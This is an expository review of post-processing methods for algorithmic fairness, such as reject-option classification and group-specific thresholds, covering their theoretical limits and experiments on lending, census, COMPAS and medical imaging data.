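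The user picks a fairness metric and the range it must stay within. By default, acceptance rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Among the pairs that qualify, the code chooses the one with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. If no pair qualifies, it issues a warning and chooses the pair with the lowest signed value of the metric. Because the metric is the disadvantaged group's rate minus the other group's, this can be the pair that treats the disadvantaged group worst.

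The AIF360 documentation lists two other metrics, the gap in true positive rates and the average odds difference. The average odds difference is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The second lender, with true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% in one group and 70% and 30% in the other, would get a perfect score of zero without satisfying equalised odds.

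A movable boundary also weakens the original justification. In the library's demonstration notebook, *demo reject option classification.ipynb*, the boundary with the best balanced accuracy before any fairness constraint was 0.2674. If the scores are accurate, an applicant at that boundary has a 73% chance of a negative outcome, so the outcome is not very uncertain. Balanced accuracy gives both outcomes equal weight however rare one of them is, so maximizing it can put the boundary far from 0.5. That boundary also may not match the one used by the people who made the historical decisions.

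### What the rule guarantees

If p is accurate, reversing a decision adds |2p − 1| expected errors. B's new decision adds 0.04 and E's adds 0.16, whereas reversing either A's or F's would have added 0.30. Changing the decisions closest to 0.5 therefore loses less expected accuracy than changing the same number further away, which is the basis of Kamiran and colleagues' case for the method.

The argument counts the cost per changed decision, however, and not per point of gap closed. Changing ten decisions in a small group moves its acceptance rate much more than changing ten in a large one. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula for the most accurate thresholds under equal opportunity. For unbiased data it reduces to

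1/(2 + λ/q₁) for the disadvantaged group and 1/(2 − λ/q₀) for the other

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of all applicants who are repayers from each group, and λ is set so that the true positive rates match. If q₁ is 5% and q₀ is 45%, a threshold of 0.40 for the disadvantaged group goes with about 0.51 for the other. Reject-option classification with a fixed boundary would use 0.60 and refuse many people for no good reason. AIF360's search can find the better pair.

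Reject-option classification does not guarantee equal error rates, because each group gets a single fixed threshold. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) reviewed the documentation of several fairness libraries and found no statement of what fairness, if any, AIF360's version guarantees. The method also requires every applicant's group and a decision boundary, and a ranked list of images has no such boundary.

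### When bias reaches strong candidates

The premise fails if prejudiced lenders also reject excellent applicants. Sharma and Deshpande analyse a model of this kind, devised by Blum and Stangl, in which each real positive in the disadvantaged group has the same chance ν of being recorded as a negative, however strong the application. If the data are otherwise representative, a classifier trained on them estimates a true probability η as (1 − ν)η. With ν = 0.4, an applicant who is 90% likely to repay gets a score of 0.54, and one who is 50% likely gets 0.30.

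The right thresholds are then 0.3 for the disadvantaged group and 0.5 for the advantaged group, whose records are correct. With θ = 0.6, the original rule would still refuse disadvantaged applicants whose true probability is between 50% and 67%. It would also refuse advantaged applicants between 50% and 60%, even though they never benefited from any bias. Raising θ to 0.7 would fix the first error but make the second worse.

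Group-specific thresholds still work here, because the bias lowers scores without changing their order within the group. Sharma and Deshpande prove that enforcing equal opportunity on the biased data can recover the most accurate classifier for the unbiased population if the groups have equal base rates and the bias is not too severe. Real positives are mislabelled at random, so those still labelled positive are a representative sample, and true positive rates measured on them are correct. The weakness of reject-option classification is therefore its symmetric region around 0.5 more than its use of thresholds.

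Bias that ranks applicants in the wrong order is harder to fix. If the model gives a score of 0.1 to a woman who would certainly repay, the rule helps her only when θ is at least 0.9, and group membership alone then decides every case scored between 0.1 and 0.9. The Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification*, an online guide to the technique, lists bias in confident predictions as something the method cannot address.

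### Leaving the decision to a person

Reject-option classification always gives an answer, despite its name. The name comes from the older idea of abstention, where the system withholds its uncertain predictions and a person decides those cases. *Classification with Abstention but Without Disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) combines abstention with demographic parity. The operator sets the share of each group that the model will decide, and the method finds the most accurate rule that accepts the same proportion of those decided cases in every group. The best rule has a threshold for each group and abstains within a band around it, whose position and width depend on the group.

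Setting the bands requires a sample of scores and group memberships but no true outcomes. Schreuder and Chzhen prove that the remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of each group's sample size, however poor the original model is. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, abstaining on 1% of cases was enough to keep the original accuracy while greatly improving fairness.

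Parity holds only for the automated decisions. Suppose a model decides 80% of the applications from each group and accepts half of those. Loan officers then accept 60% of the remaining advantaged applicants and 20% of the remaining disadvantaged applicants. In total, the bank accepts 52% of the advantaged group and 44% of the disadvantaged group. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that people handle the withheld cases accurately and fairly, and warn users not to overlook this assumption.

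If a model abstains only when it is uncertain, its remaining decisions can become less fair. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) let a model that predicts high or low income abstain on about 20% of cases. Accuracy on the rest rose from 78% to 83%, but the false negative rate fell only for white men and rose for other groups. The largest gap, between white men and black women, reached 40 percentage points.

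Lenders and colleagues' own method, IFAC, also checks each prediction for unfairness. It looks for subgroups that the model treats differently from otherwise similar people, then compares each person in them with the ten most similar members of a reference group, here white men. If a prediction looks unfair and the model is confident, IFAC sends it to a reviewer. If the model is not confident, IFAC reverses the prediction, much as reject-option classification would. This halved the largest gap to 20 points, with an accuracy of 80%. Reviewers also see the comparison. For one black woman in management with a low predicted income, many of the similar white men had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might let the prediction stand. For another, the men matched her on both. Lenders and colleagues did not test how real reviewers use this information.

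Being sent to a reviewer can itself be a disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that models are often less certain about under-represented groups, whose members then wait longer and depend more on the judgement of individual loan officers. The researchers conclude that this risks unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They prefer to show staff every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, although they find it unclear whether flags improve decisions. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out both possible answers for a subgroup, so that small subgroups do not lose predictions merely because they have little data.

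## Proven limits of post-processing

Better data or more careful tuning can fix some weaknesses of post-processing, but others are mathematical limits that neither can remove. The best known is the conflict between having equal error rates across groups and having scores that mean the same thing for every group.

### Calibration conflicts with equal error rates

A score is calibrated within groups if it works as a probability in each of them, so that among loan applicants with a score of 0.7, 70% of the women and 70% of the men repay. If 0.7 instead meant 80% for men and 60% for women, a loan officer who knew this would have a reason to treat men and women with the same score differently. A score is balanced if repayers have the same average score in both groups, and so do defaulters, which extends equalised odds from decisions to scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved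 in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can be both calibrated and balanced only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof takes a few lines. In the first bank's example, 60 of the 100 applicants in group 0 would repay, and 40 of the 100 in group 1. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to its number of repayers. If defaulters have an average score of x in both groups and repayers an average of y, then

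40x + 60y = 60

60x + 40y = 40

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many pairs of averages would satisfy them. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the same conflict for yes-or-no decisions from a single identity:

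FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

Here p is the group's base rate, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of predicted positives that are actually positive. Suppose that in both groups the bank accepts 80% of repayers, and 80% of the applicants it accepts repay. It then accepts 12 of the 40 defaulters in group 0 and 8 of the 60 in group 1, so the false positive rates are 30% and 13%.

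Chouldechova applied the identity to COMPAS scores for 6,150 defendants in a Florida county, using data published by the news organisation ProPublica. Reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and its predictive values were similar for both groups at cut-offs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale. Even with equal predictive values and true positive rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. ProPublica objected to the unequal error rates, while Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the similar predictive values, and both sides' figures were accurate.

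Equalised odds post-processing therefore cannot also equalise predictive values. If the bank accepts 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, it lends to 48 repayers and 8 defaulters in group 0, and to 32 repayers and 12 defaulters in group 1. The default rate among borrowers is then 14% in group 0 and 27% in group 1. Anyone who sees both the decision and the group can act on this difference, for instance by charging group 1 more interest. Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, prove more generally that unless base rates are close or the data separate the outcomes perfectly, either the classifier treats the groups differently, or a rational person using its output gains by treating them differently in some decisions.

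The bank can prevent this by acting on the output automatically, because any later step that uses only the output keeps the error rates equal. It can also decide it doesn't need calibration, which Hardt and colleagues never require. Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which condition to drop.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, looked for a compromise that keeps calibration and equalises only one measure of error, such as the average score of repayers. Their method leaves the worse-served group alone. In the better-served group, it picks a share α of people at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, which keeps the scores calibrated but makes them less informative. Suppose repayers average 0.8 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1. Group 0's base rate is 0.6, so α must satisfy

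0.8(1 − α) + 0.6α = 0.7

which means that half of group 0 lose their individual scores. Calibration also determines the averages for defaulters, which start at 0.3 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. Afterwards group 0's average is 0.45, so the gap between defaulters has grown from 0.10 to 0.25.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative to their method has lower error, as long as nobody can improve the original predictions. They still find the result unsatisfactory because the method makes predictions strictly worse for one group and randomly selects the people affected. Sometimes no solution exists. For example, if repayers in group 1 had an average score below 0.6, replacing every score in group 0 would not close the gap. The researchers ran into the same kind of obstacle with COMPAS.

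### Correcting a finished classifier can fail badly

Hardt and colleagues' optimality theorem assumes the best possible score. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case where post-processing the most accurate yes-or-no predictor leaves it no better than a coin toss. In a lending version, half of all applicants repay. Each applicant belongs to group 1 or group 0 and has either a good or a bad payment record. Predicting repayment for group 1 and default for group 0 is correct with probability 1 − ε, and predicting from the record alone is correct with probability 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, these probabilities are 95% and 90%. Among applicants with the same outcome, record and group are independent.

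| Rule | Errors per 1,000 applicants | Satisfies equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accept group 1, refuse group 0 | 50 | No |
| Best equalised odds rule derived from those predictions | 500 | Yes |
| Accept everyone with a good record | 100 | Yes |

When the payment record and group membership disagree, group membership is more likely to predict repayment correctly, so the most accurate predictor accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Because its output is the same for everyone in a group, post-processing cannot separate repayers from defaulters within that group. It can equalise the error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, which makes the bank's decisions wrong half the time. A predictor that uses only the payment record also satisfies equalised odds and makes a fifth as many errors.

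This does not contradict the theorem, because the best possible score is a probability, not a yes-or-no prediction. In group 1, the score is 0.99 for people with a good record and 0.68 for people with a bad one. In group 0, the scores are 0.32 and 0.01. Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 select exactly the people with good records. Rounding the scores to yes or no before post-processing loses this information, so a bank should keep the probabilities.

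Keeping them is not always enough. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues limit how many features the model can use, since finite data require some limit on a model's complexity. If it can use only one feature, training selects the group, so the model's score carries no information about anyone's payment record and post-processing fails as before.

Tang and Zhang (2022) compare the two approaches more generally in *Attainability and Optimality*. They prove that post-processing a yes-or-no classifier is equivalent to training a fair one with the extra restriction that, within each group, repayers and defaulters who received the same original prediction must have the same chance of acceptance. Training directly for equalised odds with the same loss does not have this restriction, so it does at least as well. Tang and Zhang regard this result as complementary to Hardt and colleagues'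 theorem, which starts from a score.

Woodworth and colleagues recommend combining the approaches. The bank first trains a model on half of its data while limiting the gap in error rates, then post-processes it using the other half. If the gap after training is at most α, removing it through post-processing adds at most α to the error rate. With enough data, the result is close to the best fair predictor of the chosen type.

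But the first step can be very hard to compute. Assuming that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard, Woodworth and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best fair linear model. They therefore suggest a weaker criterion, equalised correlations, which restricts only the covariances between score, group and outcome. For linear models trained with squared error, correcting the model after training gives as low an error as any linear model that meets this criterion.

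### Two causal stories with the same statistics

A bank may also equalise error rates when that is the wrong remedy. Hardt and colleagues describe two scenarios that no test based on scores, groups and outcomes can tell apart.

In one scenario, the groups repay loans at different rates, and the lender knows each applicant's financial activity, which is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds a bonus for belonging to the group that repays more often, perhaps through a proxy such as the languages spoken at home. Many people would call this profiling. Equalised odds removes the bonus, so the score uses only the applicant's own financial activity.

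In the other scenario, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is wealth alone, and using it seems less objectionable. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender has to adjust the score for group membership, so that an applicant from the poorer group scores higher than an equally wealthy applicant from the richer one.

To make the two scenarios match statistically, Hardt and colleagues code both the group A and the outcome Y as +1 or −1, and assume that 88% of group +1 repay but only 12% of group −1 do. In the profiling scenario, financial activity F is Y plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate score is F + A, and the equalised odds score is F. In the wealth scenario, wealth W has the same distribution in each group as F + A, and the chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−2W)). The most accurate score is W, and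 the equalised odds score is W − A. The joint distribution of group, outcome and the two scores is then the same in both scenarios.

Two applicants, one from each group, whose most accurate score is 0.5 both have a 73% chance of repaying. If the score measures wealth, they are equally wealthy and it seems fair to treat them alike. In the profiling scenario, the applicant from group −1 has a financial activity of 1.5 and the one from group +1 has −0.5, so the score gives the first applicant no advantage for a much better record.

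Even with access to all the features, the lender could not tell which causal explanation is correct, because W = F + A is consistent with both. The lender also needs outside knowledge about what causes repayment. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of equalised odds as a reason to investigate, and they do not take passing or failing the test as proof of whether a predictor is fair.

### The case for a single threshold

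*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives a similar example with two imagined situations in which police search "red" and "blue" drivers. Each group's search rate and the share of its searches that find something are the same in both situations, and both figures suggest discrimination against red drivers. But in one situation, the police search blue drivers when the chance of guilt reaches 25% and red drivers only when it reaches 30%. Searches of blue drivers are still more likely to succeed on average, because guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in that group.

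Error rates also depend on people far from the threshold. For example, a bank with accurate scores might find that every applicant has either an 80% or a 30% chance of repaying. It lends to everyone above 50%.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an 80% chance | 60 | 20 |
| Applicants with a 30% chance | 40 | 80 |
| Repayers accepted | 48 of 60 | 16 of 40 |
| Defaulters accepted | 12 of 40 | 4 of 60 |
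| True positive rate | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7% |

The bank treats equally risky people in the same way, yet its true positive rate is twice as high in group 0.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, argue that equalising error rates has real drawbacks in such cases. They study pretrial detention. If detaining one person does as much harm as a fraction c of a violent crime, the greatest immediate benefit comes from detaining everyone whose probability of committing such a crime is at least c, whatever their race. To equalise false positive rates while losing as little of that benefit as possible, a court generally needs a separate threshold for each race. It might detain white defendants at a risk of 10% but black defendants only at 20%. It would then release some people who pose a higher risk than others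 it detains, and it would no longer hold everyone to the same standard.

This argument depends on accurate risk estimates. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) shows that a lender who systematically underestimates one group's scores accepts too few of its members, and that fairness criteria can then improve outcomes in more cases. Corbett-Davies and colleagues leave out long-term effects and acknowledge that maximising public safety alone can produce stark racial disparities.

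Unequal error rates can also do measurable harm to people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of two groups differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Morgan and Pass cite ProPublica's false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If a high-risk label added ten months, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who would not. Supporters of a single threshold want to treat people with the same estimated risk alike, while supporters of equalised odds compare people who turn out to behave alike.

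### Similar applicants with different odds

Equalised odds often requires random decisions, which can give people with almost the same score different chances of a loan. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined the two-threshold method on US credit scores. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 was 6.6 times more likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times more likely to default than the one with 25. This violates individual fairness, the principle of treating similar people similarly.

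The odds also differed between groups. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance of a loan, a chance no white applicant could get at any score, and no black applicant had a 50% chance. Small and colleagues propose a criterion called equalised individual odds, which requires every chance of acceptance that exists in one group to exist at some score in every other group. This requirement is fairly weak because the score can differ between groups, but the two-threshold method fails it whenever the groups' coins have different weights.

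Their solution replaces the flat region between the two thresholds with a continuous, rising curve. The curve's steepness is limited, so a small change in score cannot change the odds much. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 is now 2.6 to 5.25 times more likely to get a loan than the one with 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy and group fairness barely change. The decisions are still random, though, so the applicant with 25 may get a loan while the one with 49.5 does not.

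Tang and Zhang prove that a rule without randomness can satisfy equalised odds only under restrictive conditions on the data. Woodworth and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a sample that has two loan repayers in one group and three in the other. Without randomness, the possible acceptance rates for repayers are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second, so they match only if the bank accepts every repayer or none.

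### Levelling down

The second lender, which had only yes-or-no predictions, achieved equality by making decisions worse for group 0 without helping group 1. The same can happen with accurate scores, as in the bank where everyone has an 80% or a 30% chance of repaying. To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank could raise group 1's true positive rate to 80% by lending to two thirds of that group's low scorers at random. This would add about 16 repayers and 37 defaulters, a net increase of 21 errors. Or it could lower group 0's rate to 40% by refusing half of that group's high scorers at random. This would turn away 24 repayers and 6 defaulters, a net increase of 18 errors. If both kinds of error count equally, the optimal solution is to refuse people in group 0, and nobody in group 1 gains a loan.

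In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that enforcing group fairness in this way creates avoidable harm. They blame the field's default assumption of strict egalitarianism, which judges justice solely by equality. A measure of only the gap between groups gives both of the bank's options the same perfect score. Moral philosophers had already named this problem the levelling-down objection: a strict egalitarian would rather have everyone equally badly off than some people better off than others. In response, the philosopher Campbell Brown argues that those who use the objection must explain what it means for one outcome to be better than another in some respect.

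In 2016, Hardt and colleagues had defended the lost profit as an incentive to predict better for every group. They added that under equalised odds this incentive is no weaker for smaller groups, whereas a lender interested only in profit may not bother to improve its predictions for a small minority.

This defence works only if the lender can improve its predictions, but Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when it no longer can. The lender then refuses loans to people who would have repaid, and its predictions don't get better as a result. The incentive to improve predictions is also weaker when someone other than the operator bears the harm from errors, as when a court detains people who would not have committed a crime.

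Changing the loss can change which group the method adjusts. If the bank in the example treats refusing a repayer as 10% worse than accepting a defaulter, the optimal solution is to lend to more people in group 1 and leave decisions for group 0 unchanged, even though most of the new borrowers will default. A bank that wants the disadvantaged group to gain therefore has to include that aim in its loss or add it as a constraint.

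## Experiments on credit, census and survey data

The losses a fairness rule causes, and who gains from it, depend on the people it applies to. Hardt and colleagues calculated both for real credit scores, and later researchers ran tests on income, employment and health insurance records. Most of this evidence comes from tabular data, in which each person is a row of recorded facts such as age and occupation, and much less comes from images.

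### What fairness cost a lender

The credit study uses 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. The protected attribute is race, grouped as Asian, black, Hispanic and white. A defaulter is anyone who left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days during the next 18 to 24 months.

Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and 82% of people with that score do not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagine a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of repaying. For this lender, one default cancels the profit from 82/18, or about 4.6, good loans. They then found the most profitable thresholds under each rule:

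| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Using a single threshold for all applicants costs the lender almost nothing, but it makes black applicants who would repay much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would. Demographic parity reverses this disadvantage, while equal opportunity removes it and costs the lender less than a quarter as much.

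Equalised odds costs 19.8% of the profit and equal opportunity only 7.2%, because the scores predict repayment best for white applicants. Suppose that lending to 70% of repayers in each group means also lending to 10% of white defaulters and 20% of black defaulters. Equal opportunity requires only that the 70% be the same for both groups, so the lender can keep the white false positive rate at 10%. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates too, so the white rate has to rise to 20% to match. If there are 200 white defaulters, that adds 20 bad loans, which cancel the profit from about 91 good ones.

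The lender can limit this loss by lending more cautiously, which was the best policy in the study. Repayers in all four groups were slightly less likely to get a loan than under equal opportunity. Equalised odds was therefore worse for the lender and for repayers in every group. Its only advantage was that defaulters also had the same chance of a loan in every group.

These percentages do not predict a real lender's losses. Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account because the higher rate shows the difference between the two rules more clearly. The chance of defaulting on a particular new loan at a score of 620 was about 2%. They also calculated the profits from each group's scores and default rates, without testing the thresholds on new applicants, so the figures leave out any error from choosing thresholds on a limited sample.

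### Reject-option classification on census data

Kamiran and colleagues tested reject-option classification on four datasets in which outcomes already differed between groups. They measured discrimination as the demographic parity difference, the gap in favourable outcomes between groups. The last two columns give the best accuracy they found when the gap in the predictions was 5 percentage points.

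| Dataset | Rows | Outcome | Groups | Gap in the data | Reject option | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16,281 | Income | Sex | 19.45 points | 84.8% | 84.5% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime | Race | 43.14 points | 77% | 67% |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 15,150 | Occupation | Sex | 29.85 points | 79.2% | 78.1% |
| Dutch census, 1971 | 99,772 | Economic status | Sex | 58.66 points | – | – |

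The researchers trained ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression and decision trees, and then widened the critical region in steps. As θ rose from 0.5 to about 0.9, the gap in the predictions shrank smoothly to zero on the first three datasets. Throughout, accuracy varied by no more than 5 percentage points on Adult, 8 on the 2001 Dutch census and 10 on Communities and Crime.

But a θ of 0.9 covers far more than borderline cases. The ensemble version also needed a large region on Communities and Crime, where the gap reached zero with a pair of models that disagreed on 37% of cases. Group membership decided the outcome in all of those cases.

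The advantage over earlier methods is large only on Communities and Crime, which is also the smallest dataset. Those methods came from research by Kamiran and his co-workers, so the comparison covers a narrow part of the field.

Part of each gap may have an acceptable explanation, such as longer working hours. Kamiran and colleagues treated each recorded attribute in turn as the explanation and measured how much of the gap remained. For the attributes they considered reasonable, such as age, their methods reduced the unexplained part almost to zero. This test considered explanations one at a time, although a real pay gap usually has several at once.

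When accuracy is measured on biased records, a prediction that corrects the bias counts as a mistake. Kamiran and colleagues therefore ran another test, training on the 1971 Dutch census and testing on a version of the 2001 census with a much smaller gap between men and women. (They give the gap as 28.23 points in one place and 24.23 in another.) This time, as θ increased, accuracy rose until the gap in the predictions had fallen to about 20 points, then declined.

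One would expect this result if the 1971 records undervalued women. But the gap between men's and women's economic status also shrank over those 30 years, so any method that moved the predictions towards equality would have made them more accurate for 2001, whether or not the people it relabelled had faced discrimination in 1971.

### Comparing 11,000 models

Many researchers have claimed to improve on equalised odds post-processing. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that two common mistakes distorted the comparisons. (Hardt co-invented the original method.) Researchers usually required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly but let the new method leave a small gap, which helped it stay more accurate. They also used different underlying models, so a new method could perform better just because its model produced better scores.

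To correct the first mistake, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that lets true and false positive rates differ between groups by up to a chosen tolerance. In one of their examples, a tolerance of 5 percentage points made random decisions unnecessary.

Unprocessing helps compare models that have different accuracies and different gaps between groups. It removes a model's fairness constraint after training by keeping the model's scores but choosing each group's threshold for accuracy alone. Suppose a model trained without a fairness constraint is 82% accurate with a gap of 30 points, and a model trained with one is 80% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 81%, the unconstrained model probably has better scores, and post-processing it to a gap of 5 points should match or beat the constrained model's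 original accuracy. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy to 83%, that model probably has better scores and is the better one to post-process.

Cruz and Hardt's main experiments used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. The tasks were to predict income, employment, public health insurance coverage, commuting time and changes of address. Race was the protected attribute, with four groups. For each task, they tested 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, and trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings for each combination. They unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate and post-processed it to a range of tolerances. Further experiments used only the two largest racial groups or a survey of medical spending, which brought the total to 11,000 models in 11 scenarios on 6 datasets.

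On held-out test data, the single post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals. Post-processing fails badly in cases that Woodworth and colleagues had constructed, but it did not do so on any of these datasets. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the best models' scores were probably close to the best possible, which is the condition for Hardt and colleagues' optimality theorem.

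Fairness methods used before or during training still had some value, because they led to more accurate scores on three of the five survey tasks. The most accurate model was always a form of gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. It was trained with a fairness method on those three tasks and without one on the other two, income and insurance coverage. Extra computing may partly explain the gain in accuracy, since one of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

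The study also left out two popular datasets, COMPAS and the German credit dataset that Schreuder and Chzhen used, because of problems with the data. The German dataset is small, dates from 1973–75 and contains coding errors that hide some people's sex. The study's 11 scenarios and large samples provide strong evidence for post-processing on tabular data, provided that the aim is equal error rates and the operator is allowed to use race in each decision.

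### Thresholds as the best possible trade-off

Experiments can't rule out that an untested method could do better. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider every possible decision rule and prove that all those with the best trade-offs apply a threshold for each group to the true probability of a positive outcome. A rule has one of the best trade-offs if no other rule improves fairness or performance without making the other worse.

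The reason is easiest to see for acceptance rates. If a bank accepts someone with a 40% chance of repaying and refuses someone from the same group with a 70% chance, swapping the two decisions raises expected repayments without changing the group's acceptance rate. Once no such swap is left, the bank is using a threshold, accepting people in the group above a certain chance of repaying and refusing those below it.

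With other measures of fairness, the best rule can accept people *below* a threshold. Wilms and Heitz give a synthetic example in which a positive decision benefits people with a positive outcome and harms everyone else equally, which they compare to a treatment that saves patients who have a disease but causes severe side effects in those who do not. They measure fairness by the gap in average benefit between groups. For gaps below 0.18, most of the best trade-offs treat the patients most likely to have the disease in one group and those least likely to have it in the other. This narrows the gap but gives the treatment to people it will probably harm.

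Wilms and Heitz also compared thresholds with an existing training method on the Adult data. The training method was not given the protected attribute. Yet when they limited the gap in acceptance rates to 5 percentage points, its decisions resembled those from a separate threshold for each group, though the cutoffs were less sharp, because other features revealed enough about group membership. An organisation that rejects group-specific thresholds as unequal treatment may therefore get similar decisions from a model that never uses the attribute directly.

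Group-specific thresholds on a logistic regression gave better trade-offs than this training method. Wilms and Heitz picked the best of 10,000 threshold pairs on the same 40,222 people they used to report the results, which slightly favours the thresholds. Their theorem covers only one fairness measure at a time, so it does not apply to equalised odds, which needs two.

### How much data the thresholds need

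Census surveys have millions of rows, but a small lender may have data on only a few hundred past applicants. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) used synthetic data to test the effect of smaller samples. Because they created the data, they could compare each trained classifier with the ideal one.

Their simulation has two groups with the same base rate, and 20% of people belong to the minority. The researchers gave everyone the ideal classifier's label, flipped 40% of the labels at random and then deleted some of the minority's positive examples, as if a bank had lost the records of many minority borrowers who repaid. Blum and Stangl had proved that, with unlimited data, enforcing equalised odds can recover the ideal classifier from data biased in this way.

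Recovery was much less reliable with limited data. A method that enforces equalised odds during training agreed with the ideal classifier on 83.7% of new cases after training on 300 examples, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. Group-specific thresholds gave very similar results. With 3,000 examples, enforcing equalised odds during training did worse than no correction when 20% or less of the minority's positive examples were missing.

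The threshold method needs predictions of both outcomes in each group, so it sometimes could not run. A sample of 300 has about 60 people from the minority, of whom about 30 are positive, and deleting 90% of those positives leaves about 3. The method failed to run in 5 of the 50 simulations at 90% deletion and in 8 at 95%.

Real lenders may need less data, because 40% label noise is extreme and limits even the ideal classifier to 60% accuracy on the noisy labels. But the simulated model had only seven parameters, and more complex models usually need more. Akpinar and colleagues also used the same sample to train the model and set the thresholds, so their results do not show how much data is needed just to set the thresholds.

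Thresholds agreed with the ideal classifier less often than the training method did when the groups had different base rates, and also when many minority members had a missing feature. Akpinar and colleagues attribute this to the thresholds having to meet exact equality, while the training method could leave a small gap in return for accuracy. This mismatch is the first mistake that Cruz and Hardt describe, and allowing the thresholds some tolerance might have removed part of the difference.

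### Medical images and faces

Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. They argue that post-processing succeeds because gradient boosting comes close to the best possible score on tabular data, which may not be true of image models on image data.

A large study of medical images suggests that thresholds could still help. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined 133 classifiers using more than 700,000 images. Each classifier was a logistic regression on features from one of 13 existing image models, including CLIP, and applied the same threshold to every patient. Most of the classifiers detected signs of disease in chest X-rays.

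The researchers separated two possible causes of unequal error rates. A model may be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in one group, which lowers the area under that group's ROC curve. This area is the chance that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random one without it. Alternatively, the model may rank patients equally well within each group but give one group higher scores overall. If all of a group's scores are 0.1 too high, raising that group's threshold by 0.1 equalises both kinds of error without random decisions.

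The results point to the second cause. None of the 117 chest X-ray classifiers showed a statistically significant racial difference in the area under the curve at either of the two hospitals that had recorded patients' race. But false positive rates differed significantly by race for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most missed cases, as one would expect if its scores were too low.

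Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the comparison with 299 more classifiers and found the same pattern, even when the underlying image model was trained on racially balanced data. They recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test new thresholds. The cause also remains somewhat uncertain. They could have missed small differences in ranking in the smaller groups, and two ROC curves can have the same area but different shapes, in which case matching both error rates could still require random decisions.

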